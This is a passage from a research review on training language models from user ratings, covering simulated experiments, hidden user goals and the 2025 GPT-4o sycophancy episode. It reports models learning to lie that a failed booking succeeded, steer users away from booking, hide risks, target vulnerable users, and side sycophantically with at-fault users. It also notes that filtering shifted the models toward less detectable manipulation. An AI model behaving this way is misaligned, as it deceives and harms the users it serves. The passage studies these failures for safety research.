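Williams and colleagues tested what happens when nothing blocks the path through people's reactions by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their four environments covered 28 kinds of situation and about 128,000 opening prompts. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a language model rated the replies as those users would, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

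| Environment | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | 1 | To encourage harmful habits in users who wanted approval |
| Booking a ticket when the tool fails | 2 | To lie that the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the dangers and nudge the user into it |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

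The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the therapy conversations, the model used background information to identify the vulnerable 2% of users, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

Common remedies helped little. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some environments. But in the booking task, filtering stopped the lies and led the model to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

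A path-blocked objective would probably remove only some of these incentives. In the booking task, the lie makes the user believe that the booking succeeded. If the belief is delicate and the baseline comes from an honest default, the user in the calculation knows that the tool failed, so the lie gains nothing. In the risky-action task, the model raises its ratings by getting users to do something they then enjoy, and designers could block that path too. But in the political conversations, users arrive with their opinions and like hearing agreement. Agreeing scores well without changing their views, so holding those views at their baseline wouldn't stop it. The same is true of therapy users who already want approval.

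Limiting the model to short-term rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Unlike a path-blocked objective, this approach needs no baseline estimate, so it avoids leakage and contamination. But the one-step training method in *MONA* leaves a control incentive on the state and rewards of the current step. In two of the four environments, conversations lasted a single turn, so one step was enough for the model to learn harmful behaviour. A short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

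### When the system can't see what users want

The model in the 2% experiment could target people because it had information about them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when users' goals are hidden from the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give emotional support, using a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%.

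Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and the community gives a verdict. Half of the posters were at fault. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training, that figure rose by 3.1 points as scored by one language-model judge and 4.4 as scored by another. Training without such users left it unchanged.

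The models could still tell the two groups of posters apart at least as well as before, but they had become more likely to side with everyone. Among at-fault posters, the rate of siding with the poster rose by 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request.

When the models could see users' goals during training, they mostly targeted users by goal. They sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault, and became less likely to side with at-fault posters who had other goals. Hiding users' goals therefore spread the problem to everyone instead of preventing it. A company that checked only for special treatment of vulnerable users would miss this wider problem, and the standard sycophancy and empathy tests that Zhang and colleagues tried did not detect it either.

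These results also matter for the choice of baseline. As in Williams and colleagues' political conversations, users already wanted approval, so blocking changes in their preferences would not have helped. Including more validation-seeking people in the baseline would raise the estimated reward for validation, just as including more hooked people raises it for bait. When users' goals are hidden from the system, the mix of people in the baseline affects how it treats everyone.

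Both experiments used simulated users, who may respond differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and real users and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models. In real conversations, sycophancy from either side encouraged more from the other, whereas in simulated ones the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A simulation could therefore exaggerate how sycophantic users are but miss how real users and models make each other more sycophantic.

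Zhang and colleagues also examined publicly released models that other groups had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models sided with them more often than their base models did. The models also differed in data and training methods, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Zhang and colleagues had predicted the effect in advance for two models, but only one clearly showed it.

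### Deployed systems

A well-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have increased sycophancy together. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

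In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The case shows that a deployed system can go wrong after training on user reactions, but several things changed at once, so we can't isolate the effect of the ratings. We also can't tell from this case whether the model gained approval by changing users or by giving them what they already wanted.

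Nobody has publicly reported training a deployed system on an estimated path-blocked return. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective only in simulated environments, and the experiments with bluffing agents used toy games. The studies of HIV patients and medical interns used real data to estimate related effects, but neither reported deploying a learned policy.
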